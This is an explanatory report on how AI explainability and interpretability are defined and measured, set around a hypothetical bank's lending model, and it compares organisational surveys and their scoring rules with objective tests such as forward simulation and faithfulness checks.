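# Measuring explainability and interpretability: survey instruments compared with objective measures

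## What is measured when a system is called explainable

Explainability and interpretability describe how well people can understand why an AI system gave a particular output or how it works in general. They matter most when an output affects someone's life. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international technical specification on explainability, gives the examples of a judge who has to decide how far to rely on a computed bail-risk score and a doctor who may want to overrule an automated diagnosis that looks atypical.

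Organisations, regulators and researchers measure explainability in two ways. They give questionnaires to managers or users, or they run tests in which users predict what a system will do, or researchers change an input and check whether an explanation still holds. Both methods produce a figure labelled "explainability", but two such figures may be barely related.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people already trust it after long study and use. Their example is sorting mail by postal code. Explanation is needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from the system. A lender may want fair decisions, for example, but no list of tests captures everything the lender means by "fair". An explanation gives people a chance to notice a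 bad reason for a decision that the tests don't cover.

### A lending model and its explanations

A hypothetical bank uses a neural network, a program made up mostly of adjustable numbers called weights, to decide on personal loans. The network receives each application as a row of numbers representing the applicant's income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. It multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats the process over several layers. The output is a single number, the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It goes through thousands of past loans, compares each estimate with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

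This is why the bank can own a system it does not understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. The bank can print out every weight and still not know why a given applicant failed. ISO/IEC similarly state in a note to their definitions that access to millions of parameters does not usually provide an intelligible account.

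So the bank adds a second piece of software that analyses the finished network and produces a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made by a separate method after training. The bank's version is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. For one refusal the scores might be −0.40 for existing debt, −0.25 for years in the job and +0.10 for income, and the bank turns the two negative scores into sentences in the refusal letter. For a photograph, the scores would appear as a heat map over the pixels. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that post-hoc methods rarely capture a complex model's reasoning in full, because they approximate the model with something simpler, and that two methods can give conflicting explanations.

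The bank could instead have used a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short points table that a clerk can apply by hand. The bank would then not need a second program to explain its decisions, though applicants might still misread the table.

### Three sets of definitions

A bank writing a policy on explainability would probably look for an official definition. Besides the ISO/IEC specification, it would find *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter on the subject in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It might also consult the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The wording in these sources differs more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

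| | Explainability | Interpretability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation"; the "how" of a decision | "the meaning of AI systems' output", given what the system is for; the "why" of a decision | how far information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it; "what happened" |
| ISO/IEC | a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend "the reasons for the system's behaviour" | no separate concept, apart from "intrinsic interpretability" for models with a readable decision process | "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders" |
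| Stanford HAI | ability to give an "understandable, context-appropriate rationale for system outputs", with the key factors | no definition | disclosure of a system's use, purpose, scope and general functioning, plus the ability of authorised parties to inspect and verify it |

The definitions conflict over the bank's refusal letter. Under Stanford HAI's definition, a letter that names the main factors behind a refusal counts as explainability. NIST say that describing why a system made a particular prediction addresses poor interpretability, and they reserve "explainability" for the mechanism. Two managers at the same bank could therefore give opposite answers to "Is your lending model explainable?" and both be right under the definition each one uses. NIST are also revising the framework, so the wording may change again.

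ISO/IEC acknowledge that the field suffers from "terminological inconsistency" and do not distinguish explainability from interpretability. They use "explainability" as an umbrella term and warn that some circles call the same thing "interpretability". Doshi-Velez and Kim use "interpretability" for the ability to explain something to people, or show it to them, in terms they can understand, which would cover the letter. Barez and colleagues use the word for an attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it behave in a certain way, by doing more than observing its outputs. Their usage is closer to what NIST mean by explainability.

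Transparency is a less troublesome term, but its definitions still differ. NIST's definition requires information to be available, while ISO/IEC's requires someone to have communicated it. A model description on page 40 of the bank's website could meet NIST's definition but not ISO/IEC's.

From here on, explainability is the extent to which people can get understandable reasons for a system's outputs. Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how the model produces those outputs, including its internal workings. Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its use, data, purpose and limits. For example, a bank can disclose all of these facts about its lending system without explaining why it refused any particular loan.

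### Five objects of measurement

People apply "explainable" to at least five things, each with its own kind of evidence, so defining the terms does not settle what to measure. The hypothetical bank has figures for all five.

The first thing measured is the organisation's practices. The bank has a policy of giving reasons for every refusal, has named an owner for the model, and has staff who review complaints. It meets nine of the ten items on a checklist. The evidence is the bank's documents and conduct, which would look the same if it replaced the network with a different one.

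Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand a system. Refused applicants give the statement "I understand why the bank turned me down" an average rating of 4.4 out of 5.

Demonstrated understanding is what people can show in a scored task. In one such task, which researchers call forward simulation, the bank gives the same applicants twenty new applications with their attribution scores and asks them to predict which ones the model will approve. The model approves half of them. The applicants predict eleven of the twenty decisions correctly on average, and random guessing would average ten.

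Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what determines the model's output. When the bank's analysts alter the figure for years in the job, which most letters give as a reason, the estimate barely changes, but it changes a great deal when they alter the postcode, which no letter mentions. Researchers have several formulas for turning such checks into a score, and the letters would do badly on any sensible one.

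Finally, a measure can concern knowledge of the model's internals, meaning what anyone has established about how it computes its output from its input. The bank has no such knowledge. Its analysts know that the postcode matters, but not whether the network uses it as a stand-in for wealth or combines it with income in some other way.

This bank would score well on a questionnaire about policies and customer satisfaction but fail a technical audit. The reverse could happen if the bank replaced its letter with the full output of a better attribution method, which lists sixty inputs with a score for each. Faithfulness would rise, but applicants' ratings would drop sharply because hardly any of them could understand the output. ISO/IEC note that an explanation meant for end users can favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings.

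Under the specification, an explanation may express either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to reach the decision, with no assumption about what produced it. For example, heavy debt might be enough to refuse a loan, so a letter citing the debt could count as an explanation even if the system refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode. Anyone who wants explanations to be faithful to the actual causes has to ask for that separately.

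### Reliability, validity and correlation

Reliability is how consistent a measure is across items, raters or occasions. Suppose two reviewers at the bank score the same letters for clarity, and one typically gives 8 out of 10 where the other gives 3. The average of 5.5 then depends mostly on which reviewers scored the letters.

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is named after. Suppose the bank rewrites its letters in a warmer tone without changing the reasons, and the understanding ratings rise from 3.9 to 4.4. The questionnaire may be reliable, giving consistent results from week to week, but it partly measures tone. NIST uses "valid and reliable" differently, to describe an AI system that performs as required. A system can meet that standard even if no questionnaire about it is valid or reliable.

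Correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If five applicants rate their own understanding 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and then predict 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 of the twenty decisions correctly, the correlation is +1. If they instead get 16, 10, 14, 18 and 12 right, it is 0, and the ratings do not indicate who will do well. The correlation can be high even when applicants overrate their understanding. With 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 correct answers it would again be +1, although the applicant who claimed full understanding did no better than someone flipping a coin.

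### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much work on interpretability relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable and then try to build better models of that class, but they had no way to compare, for example, a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few typical examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which most later work still cites in some form.

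*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real experts doing the real task. The bank's loan officers would work through actual applications with and without the explanations, and be scored on how many wrong refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline of how much an explanation written by a human colleague would have helped. This type of evaluation gives the strongest evidence for a particular use, but it is also the most expensive.

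*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. The researcher may ask participants which of two explanations is better, or use forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, participants say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. Choosing between explanations shows a preference, which is close to perceived understanding, while both simulation tasks require an answer that can be wrong.

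*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no human participants. It uses a computed score as a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the number of inputs the explanation mentions or a measure of its faithfulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or score, though they also considered it acceptable for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. They left open which scores predict success on which real tasks. They suggested testing many methods on many tasks to find out, but admitted that this would be costly because each combination needs a test in a real application.

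None of the three levels covers an organisation's practices, so a bank that reports only its policies has not evaluated an explanation in this sense.

Researchers mostly evaluate explanations at the least demanding level. Baer and colleagues report that machine-learning research relies heavily on computed scores and that user studies are comparatively rare. They tested whether one such score, faithfulness (which they call correctness), carries over to people's understanding. Two hundred participants saw graphs of a signal over time, each with a highlighted region that supposedly showed what a simulated AI had used to classify it. The researchers had built the classifier, so they knew the true region and could set the highlight's overlap with it at 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each participant practised on twenty graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision on twenty more without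 it.

Participants' predictions were less accurate when explanations were 70 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, but accuracy did not fall further at 55 per cent, and the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. A few predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group given fully correct explanations, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. The task was deliberately artificial so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Loan applicants, who have firm ideas about why banks refuse people, may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a small gain in faithfulness does not necessarily help users.

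### No common yardstick over time

Nobody can say whether AI systems are becoming more explainable, perhaps because researchers measure so many different objects with so many different instruments. Stanford HAI reports that no standardised data exist for tracking explainability, fairness or privacy from year to year.

Their own chapter on responsible AI, for example, lists nine safety and responsibility benchmarks that developers might report, on topics such as bias, security and factual accuracy, but none of them scores explanations. It also includes two transparency indices. On one of these, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers averaged 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. That index scores what companies disclose, so a company could gain points without making any output easier to understand. The chapter also includes survey answers, in which 36% of organisations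 called explainability a relevant risk in 2025 and 23% said they were actively mitigating it. Its count of conference papers combines explainability with transparency.

Researchers do compute explainability scores within single studies. Stanford HAI describes a 2024 study in which Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four sets of facial data and found that adding noise to protect privacy made the models less explainable. Researchers can use such a score to compare models in the same experiment, but the invented bank can't use it as a benchmark for its refusal letters. To find out whether the letters have improved since last year, the bank will have to repeat its own measurement with the same definition, questions and tasks.

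## How to survey an organisation about explainability

The hypothetical bank can repeat its own measurements every year, but it needs a survey to compare its practices with those of other lenders. The survey's designer has to choose who answers, which systems the answers cover, what type of questions to ask and how to score the answers. These choices can greatly change the result even if every respondent tells the truth.

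Most of them appear in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which scores organisations on how many "responsible AI" practices they have adopted. Fifth Quadrant is a research company, and the Australian government's National AI Centre sponsored the index. In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey financial firms every few years, and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey ask organisations which AI risks they consider relevant and which they are working to reduce.

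### Who answers

Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people in April and early May 2025 through a specialist online panel, a pool of business people who have signed up to take surveys. All worked for Australian organisations with at least 20 employees and had significant influence over AI strategy. One in five was a chief information or technology officer and 18% were general managers or directors, while only 5% were heads of AI governance, risk or ethics.

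A chief technology officer probably knows whether the organisation has an AI strategy, but may not know whether the complaints team can explain a particular refusal. Someone who championed an AI project also has a reason to think well of it. Fifth Quadrant treats each respondent as one organisation, so an organisation's score depends on which manager was on the panel. A designer with more money could ask two people in each organisation to answer separately. If they disagree on half the items, the survey isn't reliable enough to rank organisations. Sending each question to someone likely to know the answer, such as a data scientist for questions about explanation methods, would also help, as would letting people answer "don't know".

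Fifth Quadrant accepted only organisations that had deployed AI or were deploying it, so the results cannot be generalised to Australian business as a whole. Panel members may also differ from managers who never take surveys, and a larger panel would not remove that difference.

Regulators have better access to firms. The 118 respondents to the UK survey were firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The Bank of England published only anonymised totals, but it thanked the surveyed firms' supervisors for their support. A firm that knows its supervisor is involved might check its answers more carefully, or it might try to appear in control. The published totals don't show which happened.

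The 2026 edition was voluntary. In a law-firm notice, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Berchem (2026) encouraged all firms to respond before the survey closed on 31 July. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a trade-press report on the results, 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey. The share using AI was 86%, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparison.

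The mix of respondents alone could produce a change of that size. In 2024, 95% of the insurers used AI, compared with 57% of the financial market infrastructure firms, a group that includes exchanges and payment companies. A sample split evenly between the two would put AI use at 76%, and a later sample with four insurers for every infrastructure firm would put it at 87%, even if no firm had changed anything. A survey designer who wants to track explainability over time needs to survey the same organisations again, or at least report each sector separately.

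### Which systems the answers cover

Fifth Quadrant introduced its list of practices with the question "Has your organisation done any of the following?" A manager could truthfully say yes because of one well-documented chatbot, even if the organisation's system for screening job applicants had no documentation. Of the 418 organisations, 67 were still implementing AI, so some of their answers may have concerned systems that nobody had used yet.

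About two-thirds of Fifth Quadrant's respondents used AI systems from outside vendors. Checking a vendor's performance claims when planning to use third-party or "black box" models was the least common practice in the survey, at 21%. Some of the other 79% had presumably bought nothing that needed checking. A "not applicable" option would separate them from organisations that had bought a system without checking it.

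A question about a whole firm is less informative when the firm has more AI systems. In the 2024 UK survey, the median firm had nine AI use cases, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones. The Bank of England reports that 81% of firms using AI employ some kind of explainability method. A bank that applies a method to one of its 49 systems counts towards that 81% the same as a firm that applies one to all nine of its systems.

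Suppose the hypothetical bank has 40 AI systems, ten of which affect customers. It explains eight of those ten and none of the other thirty. It can truthfully report that it uses explainability methods, that it explains 20% of its systems, or that it explains 80% of those affecting customers. The last figure is probably the most useful, since low-stakes systems may need no explanation. To calculate it, the survey designer has to ask for a list of systems and a rating of how much each one matters. The UK regulators asked firms to rate the materiality of their use cases, meaning their impact on the business, and firms rated 62% low and 16% high. A published breakdown of explainability methods by materiality would be more informative than the 81% figure.

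The base of each percentage matters too. The 81% refers to firms already using AI, which made up 75% of the 118, so it represents about 72 firms, or 61% of all respondents. In the same survey, 34% of firms that were using AI or planning to use it within three years claimed "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they use. That is about 34 firms, or 29% of all respondents. The firms still planning to use AI may have been rating their understanding of technology they didn't yet have.

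### What type of question to ask

Six types of question about explainability appear in these surveys. The last column of the table assumes that every answer is true.

| Type of question | What respondents answered | Result | What true answers establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a statement | Fifth Quadrant: "We are able to transparently show and explain how algorithms work" | 76% agreed | Decision makers believe that the organisation could explain some of its algorithms |
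| Checklist of practices | Fifth Quadrant: whether they had "developed supporting materials to explain the AI inputs and decision-making processes" | 42% had | The materials exist for at least one system |
| Self-rating | Fifth Quadrant: performance from 0 to 10 on giving clear explanations and letting people contest decisions | 57% gave 8 or more | Decision makers are satisfied, by their own standards |
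| Methods in use | Bank of England: which explainability methods the firm employs | 81% of AI users employ at least one | The firm applies a method to at least one system |
| Level of understanding | Bank of England: how well the firm understands its AI technologies | 34% complete, 46% partial | The firm considers its understanding sufficient to merit that label |
| Risk and mitigation | Stanford HAI: whether explainability is a relevant risk, and whether the organisation is actively mitigating it | 36% relevant, 23% mitigating | The organisation has noticed the risk, or is doing something that it counts as mitigation |

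The first three results come from the same 418 people. An organisation could, without contradiction, agree that it can explain its algorithms, rate itself 8 out of 10 and have no written materials. A consultant could therefore choose the agreement question to get a flattering headline, or the checklist to sell training.

Agreement items are quick to answer, but the answers are hard to interpret. "Transparently show and explain" combines two abilities, so an organisation that publishes its algorithm but cannot explain it cannot answer accurately. "Algorithms" could mean every system or only the simple ones. The item also does not specify who receives the explanation, although an engineer and a refused applicant need different ones. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they read. A designer can test for this by giving half the respondents a reversed version, such as "There are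 AI decisions that we could not explain to the person affected", and checking whether the results match.

A checklist item refers to something that either exists or doesn't, so someone can check it later. But the item can still be vague, as "supporting materials" could mean a leaflet for customers or a slide deck that only developers have seen. Fifth Quadrant conclude from the high ranking of documentation and explanation practices that many organisations can explain what their AI does but lack the governance to make sure it operates responsibly. That conclusion is stronger than the item supports, because an organisation can produce materials that explain very little.

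More specific items would help. To illustrate explainability, Stanford HAI describe a fraud-detection tool that shows investigators the main factors behind each alert and gives merchants a plain-language reason, along with the steps they can take in response. Each part of that example could become a question about a named system:

- Can the investigator see the main factors behind each alert?
- Does the merchant receive a reason in plain language?
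- Does the merchant learn what to do next?

If a bank met the first condition and failed the other two, its answers would show this, but not whether the factors were the real ones or whether the merchant understood the reason.

Self-ratings allow for degrees, unlike yes-or-no items. In Fifth Quadrant's question on explanations and contesting decisions, 15% of respondents gave their organisation 5 or less, 28% gave it 6 or 7, and 57% gave it 8 or more. But two banks that send identical refusal letters could rate themselves 5 and 9 because one has stricter managers. A survey designer can reduce this problem by describing points on the scale. A 5 might mean "we can explain most decisions if someone asks", and a 10 might mean "everyone affected receives a reason without asking, and we have tested whether they understand it". As with the agreement item, the designer should also split the question,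 since a respondent whose company has a good appeals process but poor explanations has to average the two.

Both the people who write survey questions about explainability methods and the people who answer them need some technical knowledge. Among UK firms using AI, 72% used feature importance and 64% used Shapley additive explanations (SHAP). More than half used three or more methods. Feature importance ranks a model's inputs by how much they matter overall. It might show that existing debt matters more than income across all of a bank's loans, but it does not explain why the bank refused a particular person.

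SHAP can explain a single decision by averaging each input's contribution across every possible combination with the other inputs. Suppose a lending model gives a typical applicant a 70% chance of repaying. Replacing the typical debt with one applicant's actual debt lowers the estimate to 40%, replacing only the income raises it to 80%, and replacing both gives 60%. Debt therefore changes the estimate by −30 points if it is replaced first and by −20 if it is replaced after income, an average of −25. Income changes it by +10 or +20, an average of +15. The two contributions add up to −10, the difference between the typical applicant's 70% and this applicant's 60%.

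The 81% includes both firms that use only feature importance and firms that run SHAP on every refusal. Even a firm that runs SHAP may keep the results in a data scientist's folder and send the applicant a standard letter, so the survey needs a question about who sees the output.

The list of methods also has to suit the technology. In the 2024 UK survey, the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees and typically works on tables of data. It made up 32% of use cases, while foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17%. DIGIT reports that by 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems that firms listed, though the categories aren't identical. A ranking of a table's columns is clearly less useful when the input is an email or a recorded phone call. A survey that offered only the older methods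 could show explainability falling simply because firms had no suitable option to choose.

The question about understanding has the opposite problem, because it requires almost no technical knowledge. The UK regulators asked firms how well they understood the AI technologies they used, whether built in-house or bought. Respondents attributed partial understanding largely to third-party models. Each firm had to give one answer for all its systems, so a bank that fully understood 30 small in-house models but knew little about one purchased chatbot might have reported either full or partial understanding.

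"Complete understanding" could mean knowing what a system is for and when it fails, or being able to trace how it computes each output. The latter is implausible for any large neural network, so most of the 34% who reported complete understanding probably meant something less demanding. Separate questions about purpose, data, known failures and internal workings would have shown what they meant.

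The question on risk and mitigation from Stanford HAI and McKinsey measures attention to explainability more than the ability to achieve it. If all the organisations mitigating explainability risk in 2025 also considered it relevant, almost two-thirds of those that saw the risk were acting on it. The rest may have been negligent or planning to act. Answers from organisations that did not consider the risk relevant are just as hard to interpret, because they could come from a company with a simple model that everyone understands or from one that had never thought about the subject. "Actively mitigating" could also mean anything from holding a committee meeting to rebuilding a model.

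The UK regulators also asked firms what constrained their use of AI. In 2024, 16% of firms called "appropriate transparency and explainability" a large constraint, 38% a medium one and 25% a small one. In 2026, according to DIGIT, 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on adopting third-party AI. This figure is separate from the 34% that claimed complete understanding in 2024, which came from a different question and a different sample. A high figure is not necessarily bad news, because a firm that names explainability as a constraint may take it more seriously than one that doesn't.

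### How answers become a score

Fifth Quadrant base their index on the checklist alone. The checklist has 45 practices in five dimensions, including six in "explainability and contestability". A practice earns 2 points if the organisation has implemented it, 1 if the organisation plans to, and 0 otherwise. Each dimension is then worth up to 20 points, however many practices it has, and the total is out of 100.

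For a dimension with *n* practices, of which an organisation has implemented *I* and plans *P*, the score is

20 × (2*I* + *P*) / 2*n*

Suppose the hypothetical bank has implemented three of the six explainability practices, plans two more and has no plans for the last. It earns 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 of the 12 available points, for a score of 20 × 8/12 = 13.3.

A company that has implemented none of the six practices but plans to implement them all earns 6 of the 12 points, a score of 10 out of 20. A company that has fully implemented three practices and has no plans for the others gets the same score, so a 10 does not show whether a company has working procedures or only plans. The published rule also sets no deadline for carrying out a plan, so the first company could score 10 every year without ever implementing anything.

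A score that ignores plans would treat an organisation that has approved a budget for explanations the same as one that has never discussed them, although the first is closer to having them. Giving half credit for plans avoids this, but the weight is the designer's judgement, and it rewards the answers that are hardest to check. A designer could instead publish two figures, one for practices in place and one for planned practices with a start date.

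Rescaling each dimension to 20 points has a less obvious effect. Dimensions with few practices give more credit for each one:

| Dimension | Practices | Average score out of 20 | Points for one practice in place | Points for one planned practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and oversight | 13 | 7 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| Safety and resilience | 11 | 8 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| Fairness | 7 | 9 | 2.86 | 1.43 |
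| Transparency | 8 | 9 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Explainability and contestability | 6 | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

Planning one explainability practice adds 1.67 points to an organisation's total, more than the 1.54 points for implementing an accountability practice. The easiest way for an organisation to raise its score is therefore to announce plans for explainability practices first.

Fifth Quadrant label each column of their score summary with the number of practices in that dimension, so readers can match each average to its dimension. The column with six practices, which is explainability and contestability, has the highest average of the five, at 10. The five averages add up to the overall mean of 43.

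The practices behind that 10 are less about explanation than the name suggests. Fifth Quadrant do not print the six as a set, but four of them appear under a heading for contestability, which means people's ability to challenge a decision:

- 42% of organisations had developed materials to explain AI inputs and decision-making processes.
- 36% had a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions.
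- 31% had invited stakeholders to give feedback on AI systems or challenge them.
- 30% had set up ways to put things right if an AI system harmed the public.

Only the first of these concerns explanation. A company could implement the other three, ignore the remaining practices and score 10 out of 20, the national average, without explaining any decision. The ability to challenge a decision is valuable, and a good explanation makes a challenge easier, but a survey designer who wants to measure explainability should score the two separately.

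These percentages also give a rough idea of how much of the average comes from plans. On average, 35% of organisations had implemented each of the four practices. If the other two practices were equally common, practices in place would contribute about 7 of the 10 points and plans the other 3. Published figures for planned practices would give the exact split.

Every implemented practice earns the same credit, however well an organisation carries it out. An organisation that wrote a page about its chatbot in 2023 gets 2 points for explanatory materials, the same as one that updates its materials for every system each month. A designer could add levels to each item, such as "for some systems", "for all systems that affect customers" and "for all of these, and reviewed in the past year". This would make the survey longer, and Fifth Quadrant's already took 15 minutes.

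### From a score to a maturity level

Managers often prefer a label to a number, so survey designers divide the scale into maturity levels. Fifth Quadrant call organisations with fewer than 25 points "Emerging" (17% of the 2025 sample), those with 25 to 49 "Developing" (48%), those with 50 to 69 "Implementing" (23%) and those with 70 or more "Leading" (12%).

An organisation that plans all 45 practices and has implemented none scores 10 in each dimension and 50 overall. This puts it at the "Implementing" level, which Fifth Quadrant describe as having "solid frameworks". Real organisations at this level had implemented 18 or 19 practices on average, so the extreme case is probably rare, and borderline cases are more likely. For example, a company with 45 points can move up from "Developing" by planning three more explainability practices, which are worth 5 points.

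A maturity level also doesn't show which dimension the points came from. Two companies at 57 points are both "Implementing", but one could have 18 points for explainability and the other 4. The bank should therefore compare its explainability items with those of other lenders one by one, rather than rely on the overall level.

Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 industries using a maturity model that assesses organisational processes, such as governance and risk management, separately from the operational measures applied to AI systems. The separation matters for explainability because an organisation can appoint a committee and adopt a policy without changing any system. In the DIGIT report's 2026 UK survey, 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards,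 but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic system reviews. A single score that gave equal credit for a policy and a review would place many of these firms in the middle of the scale, and the bank could not tell which of the two a competitor was missing.

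## Checking an organisation's answers against evidence

Comparing the hypothetical bank with other lenders only helps if the lenders' answers are accurate. A manager can give a wrong answer without lying, because the question was ambiguous or because someone else had the information. To find out how often this happens, a researcher has to check the answers against other evidence, such as documents or the system itself.

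### How honest answers go wrong

In its 2025 survey, Fifth Quadrant asked managers whether their organisation had "a timely process in place" for people who want to contest its use of AI or the results, and 80% agreed. The statement combines several claims. Suppose a bank reviews refusals that applicants dispute, but takes six months and never lets them opt out of the AI's assessment. Its manager could agree because a process exists, or disagree because it isn't timely and doesn't cover objections to the use of AI. Only 36% of the same respondents reported developing a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions.

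The statement that 76% agreed with, about being able to "show and explain how algorithms work", has a different problem, which is that it doesn't specify which algorithms. If a lender uses a points table for car loans and a neural network for personal loans, a manager there could truthfully agree or disagree, depending on which model they were thinking of. Changing the wording to "our algorithms" would not help, since both models belong to the lender.

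Some respondents may have agreed out of habit. Fifth Quadrant gave them eight statements, on subjects from privacy to fairness, all worded so that agreeing was the flattering answer. Agreement ranged only from 76% to 84%. Even in the lowest maturity group, whose members had implemented an average of four or five of the 45 practices, at least 63% agreed with each statement. In that group, 63% agreed that they could show and explain how algorithms work, but 19% had developed materials that explain AI inputs and decisions. These managers may have believed what they said, but answers that vary so little between subjects are weak evidence about explainability in particular.

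Respondents also had a reason to present their organisations favourably, since 83% in the same survey said that a responsible approach to AI gave their organisation a competitive advantage. Asking for a number leaves less room for flattering answers. For example, a manager can look up how many refused applicants asked for an explanation last quarter and how many received one. If the manager can't find these figures, the organisation may not be recording them.

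A single respondent may not know whether the organisation explains its decisions. A bank's chief technology officer might say that it does because the data scientists compute attribution scores, while the complaints manager, who has never seen one, would say that it doesn't. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Full Report* (2024) groups the answers for each explainability practice into "implemented", "plan to implement" and "no plans". These add up to about 100%, so managers who didn't know are presumably counted in one of those groups.

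Organisations are less likely to know how a model works if they bought it from a vendor. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) reviewed AI use at 23 holders of financial services or credit licences, including banks, insurers and financial advice firms. Its report, *Beware the gap* (REP 798, 2024), describes one licensee that bought most of its models and could not identify the technique behind every one. The licensee told ASIC that vendors were "hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature". Licensees in the review did not specify the technique for 13% of the AI uses then in operation, in some cases because of commercial sensitivity. A manager at a firm that relies on vendors could still report having "supporting materials to explain the AI inputs and decision-making processes" when the firm had only the vendor's marketing literature.

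### The confidence-implementation gap

One easy check is to compare a respondent's general claims with their more specific ones. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) calls the difference between self-ratings and reported practices the "confidence-implementation gap" and presents it as the survey's most significant finding.

For contestability, 57% of organisations gave themselves at least 8 out of 10 for providing clear explanations of AI-driven decisions and ways to contest them. Only 30% had set up recourse mechanisms for members of the public harmed by an AI system. The published gap is 27 percentage points.

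Recourse is a strange choice for this comparison, because putting things right after harm is neither an explanation nor a way to contest a decision. An organisation could do both of those well and still have no recourse mechanism. The survey contains practices that match the self-rating better, as well as other claims to compare them with:

| General claim | Specific practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|
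| 57% rate themselves 8 or more on explanations and ways to contest | 30% have recourse mechanisms | 27 points |
| The same 57% | 36% have a formal process for challenging decisions | 21 points |
| The same 57% | 42% have developed explanatory materials | 15 points |
| 76% agree that they can show and explain how algorithms work | 42% have developed explanatory materials | 34 points |
| 80% agree that people can challenge AI systems in a timely way | 36% have a formal process for challenging decisions | 44 points |

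An analyst could thus report a gap of either 15 or 44 points from the same 418 people. The gap also depends on which ratings count as confident. Another 28% rated themselves 6 or 7 on explanations and ways to contest, and including them would raise the 15-point gap to 43 points.

The survey's largest published gap has the same weakness. On human oversight, 58% of respondents rated themselves highly and 23% had control measures suited to self-learning or autonomous systems, a gap of 35 points. But the self-rating was about human control or intervention, and 37% had mechanisms for human intervention in AI decisions. Comparing the self-rating with that figure instead would reduce the gap to 21 points. For testing and monitoring, Fifth Quadrant reported a gap of 33 points, but the pairs of figures printed next to it differ by only 20 and 25 points.

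These gaps don't show what share of organisations overrate themselves. For example, 57% of organisations rated themselves highly and 42% had explanatory materials. The share that rated themselves highly without having any materials could be anywhere from 15%, if every organisation with materials also gave itself a high rating, to 57%, if none did. Fifth Quadrant could find the true share by counting the respondents who reported a high rating and no materials.

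The self-ratings do carry some information. The share of managers giving 8 or more for explanations and ways to contest was 37% in the lowest maturity group and 53%, 67% and 80% in the successively higher groups. However, the same manager supplied both the rating and the list of practices that determined the group, so an optimistic manager would have overstated both.

The main limit of this comparison is that both sides of the gap are self-reported. If some of the 42% have no usable materials, the real gap is wider than 15 points, and if some managers didn't know about materials a colleague had written, it is narrower. Agreement can also change when reported practice doesn't. Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, the share agreeing that people could challenge their AI systems rose from 73% to 80%, while the share reporting recourse mechanisms stayed at 30%.

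The consultancy BCG made a similar comparison earlier, in 2021, and concluded that about 55% of organisations were less advanced in responsible AI than they believed. It surveyed executives at 1,034 large organisations and asked each to choose one of four descriptions of their programme. Two per cent chose "no progress", 11% "principles defined", 52% "partially implemented" and 35% "fully implemented". They also answered 21 more detailed questions, and BCG used a statistical method to group organisations with similar answers into four stages, from "lagging" to "leading". BCG counted an organisation as overestimating its progress if the executive's description was more advanced than its stage.

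"Overestimated" therefore meant that two answers from the same person did not match. Of the executives who chose "fully implemented", 54% had overestimated in this sense, and they made up 19% of the whole sample. The other 36 percentage points of the 55% must have come from people who claimed partial implementation or less. Many of them may have been right, since an organisation at the second stage, "developing", has presumably implemented part of its programme. Transparency and explainability together were one of seven subjects in the detailed questions, so the 55% is not a finding about explainability.

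### Why two groups with the same score rated themselves differently

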